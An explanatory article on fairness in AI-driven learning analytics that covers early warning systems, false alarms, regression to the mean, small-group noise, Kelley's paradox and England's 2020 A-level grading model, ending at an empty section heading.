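# Bias and fairness in AI-driven learning analytics: how group achievement patterns can mislead support for low-scoring students

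## How student data becomes a decision about a student

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students to understand or change how they learn and progress. Schools, colleges and governments use it to compare groups of students, predict who will struggle, and decide who gets tutoring, a place in a remedial class or time with an adviser. Its best-known product is the early warning system, software that estimates which students are likely to fail, drop out or not graduate on time, so that staff can act. These estimates are based mainly on what happened to earlier students with similar records, and a pattern that holds for that group can still be wrong about an individual student. The fairness of these systems depends largely on how often such errors happen, which students they affect, and how much they harm those students.

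The Society for Learning Analytics Research, the field's learned society, first defined learning analytics in 2011 and has since rewritten the definition. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new version, in which the goal has changed from "understanding and optimising learning" to "actionable insights to enhance learning and teaching". The society now excludes purely technical work that never gets back to students or teachers. It also assigns comparisons between schools, regions or countries to a neighbouring field, academic analytics, though both fields can use the same attendance and test records.

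### Describing and predicting

Descriptive analytics summarises what has already happened, using averages, distributions and gaps between groups. For example, the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) publishes data, based on schools' own reports, showing that 31% of public school students ended the 2024–25 year behind grade level. That figure can justify a tutoring budget, but a principal can't use it to choose which students to tutor.

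Predictive analytics is meant to fill that gap. Analysts take the records of past students whose outcomes are known, fit a formula that separates those who graduated from those who did not, and apply it to current students. This produces a risk score, which ranks students by their predicted chance of a bad outcome such as not graduating. The score is only partly a step from the group to the individual, because it still describes a group, though a narrower and more relevant one. A risk of 30% means that about 30 in 100 past students with this sort of record did not graduate.

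### From a record to a flag

Montana's dropout warning system is simple enough to follow by hand. The state's education agency built it, piloted it in 2012 and offered it to every school district in 2015 as a free, voluntary tool. According to *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026), the model uses attendance, in-school suspensions, grades and credits, and the number of times a student changed schools in the past year. The agency left out race, income, disability and English-learner status.

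Take an invented ninth-grader, Ines, who has missed 12% of her school days, failed one course and changed schools once, with no suspensions. Montana's model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted facts about a student and converts the total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with weights made up for the example, that z starts at −3.5 and rises by 0.08 for each percent of days missed, 0.6 for each failed course, 0.7 for each change of school and 0.5 for each suspension. For Ines:

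z = −3.5 + 0.96 + 0.6 + 0.7 = −1.24, so her risk is 0.22

The next step is to apply a cut-off, the score at which treatment changes. Montana's software labels students "at risk" above 0.15 and "extremely at risk" from 0.35. Ines therefore receives a flag, a mark that puts a student on a list for attention because of a score. If she had narrowly passed the one course she failed, which could have depended on how one teacher marked one exam, her risk would have been 0.14 and she would not have been flagged.

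Nothing happens to Ines until someone opens the list and acts on it. Montana's training for schools sorts the possible responses into three tiers: ordinary classroom teaching, small-group support, and close work such as coaching or mentoring. The best national data on what follows a flag are old, from a U.S. Department of Education survey of 2,142 public high schools in 2014–15. Among schools with an early warning system, 85% held a meeting of teachers and administrators, 83% met the parents and 82% drew up a plan for the student. Fewer arranged regular support, with 61% assigning mandatory tutoring and 37% an adult mentor. About half coordinated the system with their other support programmes only sometimes or rarely.

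If the counsellor arranges tutoring and Ines graduates, the tutoring may have helped her graduate, or she may have graduated anyway. Her file looks the same in both cases, so the school cannot tell from it whether the flag was right. If the tutoring did work, next year's data will show Ines as a student with absences, a failed course and a diploma. A model fitted to that data will rate students like her as safer than they are without tutoring.

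### Who builds the systems, and how far they have spread

American early warning systems grew out of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which led schools to collect more data. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) traces the boom in these systems to two studies published in 2007. Researchers working with schools in Chicago and Philadelphia showed that they could identify likely dropouts well from a few routine indicators. These became known as the "ABC" indicators: attendance, behaviour and coursework.

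Most systems still start there, but some also use information about students' lives outside school. In the 2014–15 survey, 92% of high schools with a system used attendance and 91% used course grades, but 44% also recorded homelessness, 43% involvement with the criminal justice system and 31% pregnancy or parenthood. The U.S. Department of Education found that high-poverty schools were more likely than low-poverty schools to record each of these last three, so their students were more likely to have hardship outside school on file as a risk factor.

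State agencies such as Montana's and Wisconsin's build some of these systems, and companies sell many others. Several of the Montana schools that Clausen and colleagues interviewed had switched to a commercial product, usually one made by Infinite Campus. Another vendor, Panorama Education, advertises on its *Early Warning System* page that it reaches more than 2,000 districts and 15 million students. Colleges can buy finished predictions from firms such as EAB and Civitas Learning, or rent platforms such as DataRobot that automate the choice of algorithm. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Theatre*, a study of a public college in Ontario, that either way the college can see little of how a score was produced. Some universities use predictions in daily advising. At Georgia State, software tracks hundreds of indicators for every undergraduate, including missed quizzes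 and late tuition payments, and sends advisers tens of thousands of alerts a year, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*.

National governments started later. At the end of 2020, Peru's education ministry launched Alerta Escuela, a website that shows principals and tutors each student's dropout risk, and PreventionWeb describes similar efforts in Chile, Colombia and elsewhere in Latin America. Still, the OECD's *System-wide approaches are needed to leverage the potential of digital education technologies* (2023) found early warning systems for dropout in only five countries, although 19 of the 29 jurisdictions studied already tracked individual students.

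In June 2025, 62% of US public schools told NCES that they used a universal screening tool to identify students at risk. This is the most recent national figure, and Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025) reproduces the release. Comparing it with the 52% from 2014–15 doesn't show a decade's growth, because the earlier survey covered only high schools. The newer question is also broad. The questionnaire in NCES's *School Pulse Panel 2024-25 Data Collection* (2024) treats "early warning system" as one of several names for any tool that uses student-level data to systematically find students at risk. A fixed rule such as "flag everyone who misses 10% of days" would therefore qualify, even though it uses no model.

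Figures for colleges are weaker. RNL, a consultancy with an interest in student retention, polled 144 American institutions, 38 of them two-year colleges, for its *2025 Effective Practices for Student Success, Retention, and Completion* (2025). It found that 88% of the community colleges used an early-alert system, but only 3% to 8% of institutions, depending on type, used AI in early-alert messages. In a survey by EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for technology in higher education, 21% of respondents said their institution used AI tools in learning analytics. Screening students by data is therefore common, but the share of institutions that do it with a model trained on data from past students is uncertain.

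### Two kinds of error

In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 19 would leave before graduating if nobody stepped in. The software estimates a 40% risk of leaving for each of 30 students and a 10% risk for each of the other 70, and the school flags the 30.

| | Would leave without help | Would graduate without help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 40%) | 12 | 18 **false alarms** | 30 |
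| Not flagged (risk 10%) | 7 **missed students** | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

A false alarm is a flagged student who would have succeeded anyway. A missed student is an unflagged student who later failed or left. The base rate is the share of a group with the outcome in question, here 19%.

The scores in this example are calibrated, meaning that among students given a certain risk, about that share turn out to have the outcome. Of the 30 students with a 40% risk, 12 leave, and of the 70 with a 10% risk, 7 leave. Yet 18 of the 30 flags are false alarms, and 7 of the 19 students who leave were not flagged, so calibration does not rule out either error. Software that gave all 100 students a risk of 19% would also be calibrated, but its scores would give no basis for choosing among them.

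Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The flags are correct for 75 of the 100 students. A school that flagged nobody would help no one, yet it would be correct for 81 because most students graduate.

Real systems also flag many students who go on to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues report that about 90% of Wisconsin students finish high school on time, as did 70% of those the state's system rated high-risk. The high-risk group was therefore roughly three times as likely as the average student not to graduate on time. Clausen and colleagues cite a review that put the share of flagged students who graduate without further help at between a fifth and a third. No single factor explains the gap between these figures, since systems differ in their cut-offs, in the schools they cover and in whether "on time" is part of the outcome. Montana, for example, uses a lower cut-off of 0.15, and if its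 scores are calibrated, a student just above it has about an 85% chance of staying in school.

Education papers differ in what they mean by "false positive" and "false negative", so two papers can report the same false positive rate but describe opposite errors. Many follow medicine, where a positive result means that the test found the disease, and use "false positive" for a false alarm. Others, including McConvey and colleagues, treat success as the positive outcome, so a false positive in their paper is a struggling student who never reaches an adviser's list.

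### Labelled or overlooked

McConvey and colleagues illustrate both errors with a composite example drawn from fieldwork at the Ontario college. In the first weeks of term, an adviser's dashboard flags forty students, and she will spend a month working through the list. One is a nineteen-year-old who is the first in her family to attend college. The model flagged her largely because of her postal code, funding source and parents' education. She is managing well, and the adviser's call feels to her like an official judgment that she does not belong. Another student, from abroad and in his first semester, is struggling with coursework in his third language. The model rates him as likely to succeed because international students at the college completed their programmes at high rates in the past. The adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term.

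The group pattern may be accurate in both cases, yet both students were wronged. The first was given a label she did not need, and the second was overlooked when he needed help. Because advising time is scarce, false alarms also take time away from students who were missed. False alarms are easier to notice, since the young woman can tell the adviser that she is fine and the adviser can take her off the list. Nobody will have that conversation with the young man, so a college that learns from complaints will hear mostly about false alarms.

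The harm from each kind of error depends on what happens to flagged students. If they are offered optional tutoring, a false alarm does little harm beyond some embarrassment, and a missed student loses more by not getting help. Mandatory tutoring or a remedial class takes time from other subjects, so a false alarm does more harm. If a school used the same score to keep students out of an advanced course, a false alarm would shut out someone who could have done the work. Some responses are hardly support at all. The NCES questionnaire lists truancy officers and child services among the ways schools try to improve attendance. If a school sent a truancy officer to every flagged family, false alarms would do more harm than misses, and some missed students would be better off for not being flagged.

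A flag can also affect school funding. In Nevada, a risk score helps determine which students bring their school extra money, so the whole school loses money when the score misses a student. The Data Quality Campaign (2024), an American advocacy group, wants education data to "open doors for students, never close them", and warns that indicators nobody has validated can rest on stereotypes. That rule is sensible for the people who decide what a flag leads to, but it cannot be built into the score itself, because one school could use Ines's 0.22 to offer her opportunities and another could use it to deny them.

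## Why the lowest and highest scores exaggerate differences

A student who took an equivalent test a week later would usually get a different score, but early warning systems treat grades and test scores as settled facts about a student. The lowest scorers would mostly do better the second time and the highest scorers mostly worse, even with no teaching in between. A school that uses extreme scores to choose students for tutoring or enrichment is therefore selecting partly on luck, and it can easily misread later changes in their scores.

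### True scores and error

Test theory splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

A student's true score is the average they would get over many sittings of equivalent tests, with no learning in between. The error is whatever made the score from one sitting differ from that average. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) gives examples such as guessing, familiarity with the particular questions, and feeling unwell on the day.

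A true score can still be unfair. If the wording of a maths test is hard for a student who is learning English, it lowers her score at every sitting. That reduction is part of her true score, so testing her more often will not remove it.

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between students and not chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a test with a mean of 500, a standard deviation (SD) of 100 and a reliability of 0.8. Its variance, the square of the SD, is 10,000, of which 8,000 comes from true scores and 2,000 from error. The square root of the error variance is the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a student's observed and true scores:

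standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 100 × √0.2 ≈ 45

If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students score within 45 points of their true score. The 45-point figure is an average over all students. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical chapter on a test that several US states share, notes that the error depends on the student's achievement. It tends to be largest for the weakest and strongest students, because a test aimed at the average student has few questions at their level. Smarter Balanced uses an adaptive test, which adjusts question difficulty to each student, partly to reduce this problem.

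### The expected score on a second test

Suppose 1,000 students take the test and a school looks at the bottom 100. If scores follow a bell curve, these students average about 325, which is 175 points below the mean. Some have low true scores, some had a bad day, and many fit both descriptions. On average, 140 of the 175 points reflect lower true scores and 35 reflect bad luck. On a second test the luck averages out to zero, so the group should average about 360 even without extra help.

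The general rule follows from the split between true score and error. The best straight-line prediction of a second score from a first has a slope equal to the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the first. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, the scores have only the true score in common, so their covariance is the true-score variance, 8,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.8, which is the reliability. Hence:

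expected retest score = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

For the bottom tenth, this gives 500 + 0.8 × (325 − 500) = 360. The top tenth averages about 675 and should fall to 640. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 350 points to 280, so a fifth of the original gap was luck. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of students picked for an extreme score to score closer to the average next time, even without any intervention. Scores across all students remain just as spread out, with an SD of 100 on the second test, because other students have unusually good or bad luck and get the extreme scores.

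The formula assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores and to each other, that true scores do not change between the tests, and that both tests have the same mean and spread. It also assumes a linear relationship between the two scores, which holds if true scores and errors are both normally distributed. If every student learns the same amount between the tests, the formula still works for a student's distance from that test's average.

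Real students often learn at different rates. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) found that North Carolina students with more educated parents started with higher scores and also gained more each year. Their true scores were moving apart while regression to the mean pulled extreme scores together, so a low scorer's rebound could hide a real decline. Some testing agencies also adjust scores towards the average before reporting them (*Teacher bias or measurement error?*), and applying the formula to those scores would correct them twice.

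The formula predicts averages much better than it predicts individuals. A student who scores 325 has about a two-in-three chance of scoring between 300 and 420 next time.

### Students near a cut-off

If the school tutors the bottom tenth, the cut-off is a score of about 372. If those 100 students retook the test without any tutoring, about 56 would score below 372 again. The other 44 or so would score above it, and about 44 students who had been above the cut-off would now score below it.

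Most of this movement happens near the cut-off. On a retest, about 64% of the students who first scored within 10 points below the cut-off would be above it, and about 31% of those who first scored within 10 points above it would drop below. A more reliable test reduces the turnover, but even with a reliability of 0.9, about 31 of the 100 would still change places.

This kind of noise may cause part of the yearly turnover in at-risk lists such as Nevada's, and a gifted programme that admits students on one test has the same problem with high scores. *The Accuracy of Students' Novice, Apprentice, Proficient, and Distinguished Classifications* (Mulolli, Fan and Dickinson, 2025) estimates the share of students whose true scores lie in the level that the test assigned them, for each form of Kentucky's state tests.

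### Before-and-after comparisons

Schools often judge a programme by comparing students' scores before and after it. The table shows results on the same test for four imaginary programmes.

| Students and programme | Real effect | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth, useless tutoring | 0 | 325 | 360 | +35 |
| Bottom tenth, harmful remedial class | −20 | 325 | 340 | +15 |
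| Top tenth, useless enrichment | 0 | 675 | 640 | −35 |
| Top tenth, helpful enrichment | +20 | 675 | 660 | −15 |

The harmful remedial class appears to work, while the helpful enrichment appears to fail. The false effect is also large by the standards of education research. Useless tutoring appears to raise scores by 0.35 SD, which is more than the average real gain from structured human tutoring, 0.29 SD according to a review cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

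Published research contains the same mistake. Furrow (2019), in *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing*, re-examined Blumer and Beck's claim that guided-inquiry lab courses help the least-prepared undergraduates. Blumer and Beck had sorted students into quarters by their first score and tested whether each quarter improved. Furrow simulated 145 students whose two scores had a correlation of 0.6 and whose ability never changed. Over 10,000 runs, the lowest quarter typically made a large gain and the highest quarter a large loss. For bell-shaped scores, the retest formula gives the lowest quarter a gain of half a standard deviation.

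Furrow also checked whether the weakest students had really caught up. If they had improved most, scores could have been closer together on the second test, but the spread barely changed. The labs may still have helped, but the gains by quarter exaggerate how much.

Among high scorers, regression to the mean can look like evidence of cheating. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines a class that scored high on the midterm and lower on the final. Part of a high midterm score is luck, so some fall was likely even without cheating. But regression probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because under the paper's baseline assumptions about 69% of students should have scored within ten points of their midterm score, and only 2 of 59 did. A much harder final could also produce such a drop.

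A control group separates the effect of tutoring from the rise that would have happened anyway. If a school tutors a randomly chosen half of the bottom tenth, the untutored half should still rise to about 360, as the tutored half would have without help. If the tutored half averages 370, the tutoring added about 10 points. *Limitations of the pre-post design*, a textbook chapter, describes a study of language comprehension in which an untrained group improved as much as two trained groups. The chapter also attributes such false gains to practice at the test and spontaneous improvement, both of which a control group accounts for.

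A comparison group also accounts for ordinary learning. In the 2026 trial of generative AI, students who studied without AI went from 30.6% of questions correct to 56.3%. Access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. In a before-and-after study of the AI users alone, the software would have appeared to raise scores by roughly 33 points, although most of that gain came from studying.

The control group must be selected in the same way as the students who get help. *Regression Toward the Mean*, a statistics tutorial, gives the example of researchers who picked students with lower SAT scores than expected and gave them an anti-anxiety drug before a second attempt. The students improved by more than the national average, but that average came from students who were not selected for low first scores. A fair comparison would have used students who had fallen similarly short of expectations but did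 not take the drug.

A study of university courses in oceanography and physics compared students' gains after an intervention with the gains expected from regression to the mean. Faculty Focus' *Helping students who are performing poorly* reports that some students who did badly on a first exam improved remarkably, one of them from 16% to 80%. An email from the instructor helped students' exam results no more than just knowing they had failed, but a meeting with the instructor produced a larger gain than regression to the mean would explain. In the oceanography course, 80% of the students who had a meeting said they had changed their study habits "a lot", compared with 25% of those who got an email. The meetings therefore seem to have had a real effect, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated it.

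Schools that cannot withhold help at random can compare students just above and below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. With the cut-off at 372, students who scored 371 and 373 have expected retest scores less than 2 points apart. If the school tutors only the lower group and it does much better than expected relative to the higher group, the tutoring is the likely reason. The result holds only for students near the cut-off, so it may not apply to those who scored 250. The method also fails if teachers can move particular students across the cut-off.

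In *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions*, Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) studied Chile's 900 Schools Program, which gave extra resources to schools with low average scores. They showed that conventional methods overstate the effects of such programmes, because a school that has just had an unlucky year tends to recover even without extra help.

### Small schools at both ends of a ranking

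A school average is also partly luck, because it depends on which children happened to enrol that year. The variance of an average of n independent scores is the variance of one score divided by n. Its standard error is therefore:

standard error of a group average = SD / √n

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 100, the standard error of the average is 20 points for a class of 25 and 5 points for a school of 400. If every school had the same true average of 500, about 7% of schools with 25 students would average above 530 and another 7% below 470. Almost no school with 400 students would do either. Real errors are often larger because students in one room share the same disruptions, such as Kane and Staiger's example of a dog barking in the car park on the day of the test.

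*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) takes its title from this formula, which Abraham de Moivre derived in 1730. Howard Wainer calls it dangerous because people who do not know it have made serious mistakes for centuries. One of his examples is the American movement for small schools, whose supporters pointed out that small schools were unusually common among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this with fifth-grade scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the top 50 schools were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), four times as many as expected if size and scores were unrelated. But nine of the bottom 50 were also among the 50 smallest. Across all the schools, size made almost no difference to fifth-grade scores, and in eleventh grade, students at larger schools did better.

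By 2001 the Gates Foundation, a leading funder of small schools, had given about $1.7 billion to education projects. In 2005 it moved away from breaking up large high schools. Wainer blames the small-schools movement on ignorance of the formula. That is only partly fair, because supporters claimed other advantages for small schools, but his data show that a list of top schools is not evidence that small schools teach better.

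North Carolina made the same mistake with its school awards. Each year from 1997 to 2000, it honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains. Kane and Staiger found that 27.7% of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth, although average gains did not differ significantly by size. Small schools were also more likely to get an assistance team, which the state sent to its worst performers. Kane told Education Week (2001) that such systems were "picking out lucky and unlucky schools".

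Yearly changes in scores are even noisier, because each one includes the errors in two years' scores. The correlation between successive changes would be −0.5 if schools never really changed, because a lucky year would raise one change and lower the next by the same amount. It would be 0 if every change were permanent and unrelated to the last. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina, the correlation was −0.37, which implies that about three-quarters of the variation in yearly changes was temporary.

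Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act would have required schools to improve in both maths and reading every year. Between 1994 and 1999, the share of North Carolina students who were proficient in maths rose from 55% to 70%, and other states envied the state's progress. Yet fewer than 2% of its schools improved in both subjects five years in a row, so the rest would have failed the requirement.

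Noise can also affect racial groups unequally. To win an award in California, a school had to meet its target overall and for every sizeable racial, ethnic or low-income group, so each additional group gave it another chance to miss a target through bad luck. Among the smallest fifth of schools, racially diverse ones were about half as likely to win as racially uniform ones, even though their scores had grown slightly more. Kane and Staiger estimated that this effect alone made African American students nearly 5% less likely to attend an award-winning school.

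### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to test more than once. Averaging three equivalent tests would cut the standard error of measurement from 45 points to 26 and raise reliability from 0.8 to 0.92. Students in the bottom tenth of that average would rise by about 13 points on a fourth test, compared with 35 points on a retest for students selected using a single test.

Retesting only the students below the cut-off is cheaper and clears those who scored low through bad luck, but it misses those who scored above the cut-off through good luck. Some states already have repeated scores for everyone. Florida tests students in reading and maths three times a year, according to the Florida Department of Education's *Evidence of Reliability and Validity*. These tests track progress through the year, so a plain average of the three would mix learning with luck. A school could instead average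 how far above or below the state mean a student scored each time.

For schools, combining several years of data also reduces this exaggeration. Kane and Staiger found that a weighted average of past scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in later performance as one year's score did. In most cases, a simple average captured more than half of that improvement. However, when a school really changes, its average will take years to reflect it.

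Statisticians can also pull each group's average towards the overall mean, by more when the group is small. They multiply the group's distance from the mean by a weight:

weight = variance of true group averages / (variance of true group averages + SD²/n)

Suppose true school averages have a standard deviation of 30 around a mean of 500, and two schools both have an observed average of 440. For the school with 25 students, the observed average gets a weight of 900 / (900 + 400) = 0.69, so the estimated true average is 458. For the school with 400 students, the weight is 0.97 and the estimate is 442.

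Rosendahl, Gill and Starling (2024), in *Stabilizing School Performance Indicators in New Jersey*, tested a fuller version of this method, which also uses a group's own past scores and those of similar groups elsewhere. According to a summary by the Institute of Education Sciences (2024), using this method would have removed 23% of the schools on the state's main list for support and replaced them with a similar number of others. On a second list, based on the results of student groups within schools, 31% would have left. Nobody knows these schools' true performance, so the figures show how much the lists depend on the method, not how many schools were wrongly listed. The method worked less well for absence and graduation rates, which matter more to early warning systems than test scores do.

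The usual alternative is to ignore groups below a minimum size, which states set at between 10 and 30 students. Rosendahl and Gill (2024) object in *A Solution for Promoting Accuracy and Equity in Measures of School Performance* that this makes some students invisible and can keep resources from those who need them most. In a study for Pennsylvania, the research centre REL Mid-Atlantic found that the state could lower its minimum from 20 students to 10 and still get more reliable results than before. At least one more group would then count at 61% of schools. The Fordham Institute reports that Pennsylvania's education department then worked with the researchers to use the method in its 2022 school designations.

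Pulling small groups' averages towards the overall average understates how different the truly exceptional groups are. A small school whose students are in serious trouble will look less troubled than it is until several years of low scores outweigh the adjustment. A school can also pull one student's score towards the average of the student's group, but then two students with identical scores may get different estimates because they belong to different groups.

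## What a group's average says about one student

Two groups of 1,000 students take the same test. One group averages 60 points and the other 66, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. With this many students, a 6-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet if a school picked one student at random from each group, the student from the lower-scoring group would have the higher score about 39% of the time.

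### How much two groups overlap

Statisticians often measure how much a group matters by the share of the variation in scores that membership explains. Both group averages lie 3 points from the overall average of 63, so the variance between the groups is 3² = 9. The variance within each group is 15² = 225. Hence:

share explained by group = 9 / (9 + 225) ≈ 0.04

The other 96% of the variation lies among students in the same group. A guess of 63 for every student would typically be off by 15.3 points, compared with 15.0 points for a guess of each student's group average.

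Suppose the school wants to tutor everyone who scores below 45 but, instead of looking at individual scores, it tutors the whole lower-scoring group.

| | Below 45 | 45 or above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring group (tutored) | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |
| Higher-scoring group (not tutored) | 81 | 919 | 1,000 |

About 84% of the students it tutors did not have a low score. It also misses 81 of the 240 low scorers, or about a third, because they belong to the other group.

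The school could still truthfully say that students in the lower-scoring group are twice as likely to score below 45. Such ratios grow at more extreme cut-offs. Students in the lower-scoring group are almost three times as likely to score below 30, although 98% of them score above 30.

### Patterns that change inside a group

Another mistake, called the ecological fallacy, is to assume that a pattern across groups must hold among the people in them. The sociologist William Robinson made it famous in 1950 with census data. US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less likely than other residents to be literate. Many of them had settled in states where literacy was already high.

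The same thing can happen with schools. At one imaginary school, 10% of the students are recent immigrants, who average 55 on a test while their classmates average 60. At another, 40% are recent immigrants, who average 67 while their classmates average 72. The first school's overall average is 59.5 and the second's is 70. A district that compared only the overall averages could conclude that recent immigrants need no extra help, even though they average 5 points below their classmates at both schools.

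Combining groups can reverse a comparison, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Wainer (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox*, gives an example from the 1992 round of a national maths test for eighth-graders.

| | Nebraska | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| White students | 281 | 283 |
| Black students | 236 | 242 |
| Other students | 259 | 260 |
| **All students** | **277** | **271** |

New Jersey had the higher average in every group, but Nebraska had the higher average overall. White students had the highest scores in both states, and they made up 87% of Nebraska's eighth-graders but only 66% of New Jersey's. When Wainer recalculated both averages as if each state had the country's racial mix, New Jersey led by 273 to 271.

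Which average is better depends on the question. In Wainer's example, a business looking for a state with many strong maths students should use the original figures, while a parent choosing where to send a child to school should use the adjusted ones. Even the adjusted figures don't prove that New Jersey's schools taught better. Wainer warns that splitting the students another way, such as by family income, could change the result again.

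Comparisons over time have the same problem. Between 1988 and 1998, the average score on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, rose from 504 to 514. But when students were grouped by their high-school grade average, the average score in every group, from A+ down to C, fell by 2 to 4 points. More students were getting high grades, so the A students of 1998 were a less select group than those of 1988.

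### Different estimates from the same score

Even a school that avoids these mistakes can end up treating two students with the same score differently. This happens if it uses accurate group averages to correct for measurement error. The statistician Truman Kelley worked out the correction in the 1920s:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

This is the formula for the expected score on a second test, except that it pulls each score towards the average of the student's own group instead of the average of all students. The pull is stronger when the test is less reliable.

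In a hypothetical example, a test has a reliability of 0.8, and two groups average 60 and 75 on it. The school gives support to students whose estimated score is below 53 and places those with at least 78 in an advanced class.

| Score | Estimate if the group averages 60 | Estimate if the group averages 75 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 55 | Only the student from the lower-scoring group gets support |
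| 80 | 76 | 79 | Only the student from the higher-scoring group gets into the advanced class |

Few schools apply Kelley's formula by name. But a risk model that uses both a student's test score and group can do much the same thing, because the formula also gives the best straight-line prediction of the student's next score.

The formula does reduce error on average, because it allows for the luck in high and low scores. If each group's scores have a standard deviation of 15, a student's raw score typically differs from the true score by 6.7 points, and Kelley's estimate by 6.0.

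The school could get most of that improvement without knowing the student's group. If the two groups are the same size, it could pull every score towards the overall average of 67.5, with a weight of 0.84 on the student's own score. The typical error would then be 6.15 points. Both students who scored 50 would get an estimate of 52.8 and receive support, and both who scored 80 would get an estimate of 78 and a place in the advanced class. In this example, giving students with the same score the same estimate adds only 0.15 points to the typical error.

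Kelley's formula also makes larger errors for some students than for others. If students with a true score of 80 took the test many times, their estimates would average 76 in the lower-scoring group and 79 in the higher-scoring one. Strong students in a low-scoring group are underestimated the most, because they are furthest from its average. Of the students from that group who score 80 and miss out on the advanced class, about 37% have a true score above 78. Of the students from the other group who score 80 and get in, about 43% have a true score below 78. The estimates that are most accurate overall treat people with equal scores unequally, a problem Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown have called Kelley's paradox.

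More evidence about each student would reduce the conflict. If the school averaged three equivalent tests, the gap between the estimates for two students with the same average score would shrink from 3 points to about 1.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the same formula to explain statistical discrimination, in which an employer with no prejudice could still pay people differently because of their group. Edmund Phelps published an influential model of it in 1972, and *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated the model in terms of test theory. The employer can see an applicant's test score but not the skill behind it, so it combines the score with the average for the applicant's group, giving the score more weight if the test is more reliable, and sets pay accordingly.

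Aigner and Cain consider a group to face discrimination when its average pay is out of line with its average productivity. Kelley's formula avoids this, because the overestimates and underestimates within each group cancel out. Equally skilled individuals still get unequal pay, which Aigner and Cain regard as inevitable when tests are imperfect. Their standard may be reasonable for a whole labour market, but it is less convincing for a school, because a student wrongly kept out of an advanced class gains nothing when a luckier classmate gets in.

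Group averages need not even differ for this to happen. Suppose that two groups both average 60, but the test has a reliability of 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, perhaps because many students in the second group are still learning the language of the test. The formula gives these estimates:

| Score | Estimate with reliability 0.9 | Estimate with reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 46 |
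| 80 | 78 | 74 |

If support goes to students with an estimate below 45, the low scorer in the second group doesn't get it. If the advanced class takes students with an estimate of 75 or above, the high scorer in that group doesn't get in. Students for whom the test is less reliable can therefore miss out on both support and advanced classes, even when the groups have the same average ability. Phelps had assumed that tests were more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, partly because earlier research had shown that the SAT predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students.

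### England's A-level grades in 2020

In 2020, England used schools' past results to grade their current students nationwide. On 18 March, the government announced that it would cancel that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included A-levels, which most English universities rely on for admissions. The *Executive summary* (2020) from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, explains that each student would instead get a grade based on what they would most likely have achieved.

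Schools sent in a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. The exam boards then adjusted the grades with a statistical model. The model was meant to make judgments consistent between schools, according to Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020). Without it, students with generous teachers would have had an advantage over students with strict ones.

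For a large class, the model started with the grades earlier students at the same school had received in that subject. It adjusted this distribution for differences between the earlier and current students' previous exam results, then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. It did not use the grades the teachers had proposed. If the model allotted a class no A* grades, the best student in that class could not get one, however good her work was.

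In Kelley's formula, this is close to a test with zero reliability. There were no exam scores to weigh against the group's past results, so those results determined the range of grades and the ranking only decided which student got which grade. Very small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades because a handful of past results would have been too noisy to use.

The national totals looked normal, or even generous. Before results day, Ofqual expected A-level results to rise by around 2% (Schools Week, *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*, 2020). But the model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that schools had submitted (Carr, *A-level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades*, 2020). Many of the submitted grades were probably too high. The model could estimate how many to lower at each school, but it had little evidence about which students would have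 done worse than their teachers expected.

Much of the public argument was about social class. Carr reported that grades fell further for students from poorer backgrounds, while Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) describes the adjustments as similar across social groups overall, but larger for better-off students at grades A and A*, and larger for poorer students at lower grades. These comparisons can't show whether the model treated individuals fairly, because a strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a university place even if the average adjustment was the same for rich and poor students.

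After the outcry, the government dropped the adjustments. Students received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. This undid the downgrades but brought back the differences between generous and strict schools that the model was supposed to remove.

### What happens when race is removed

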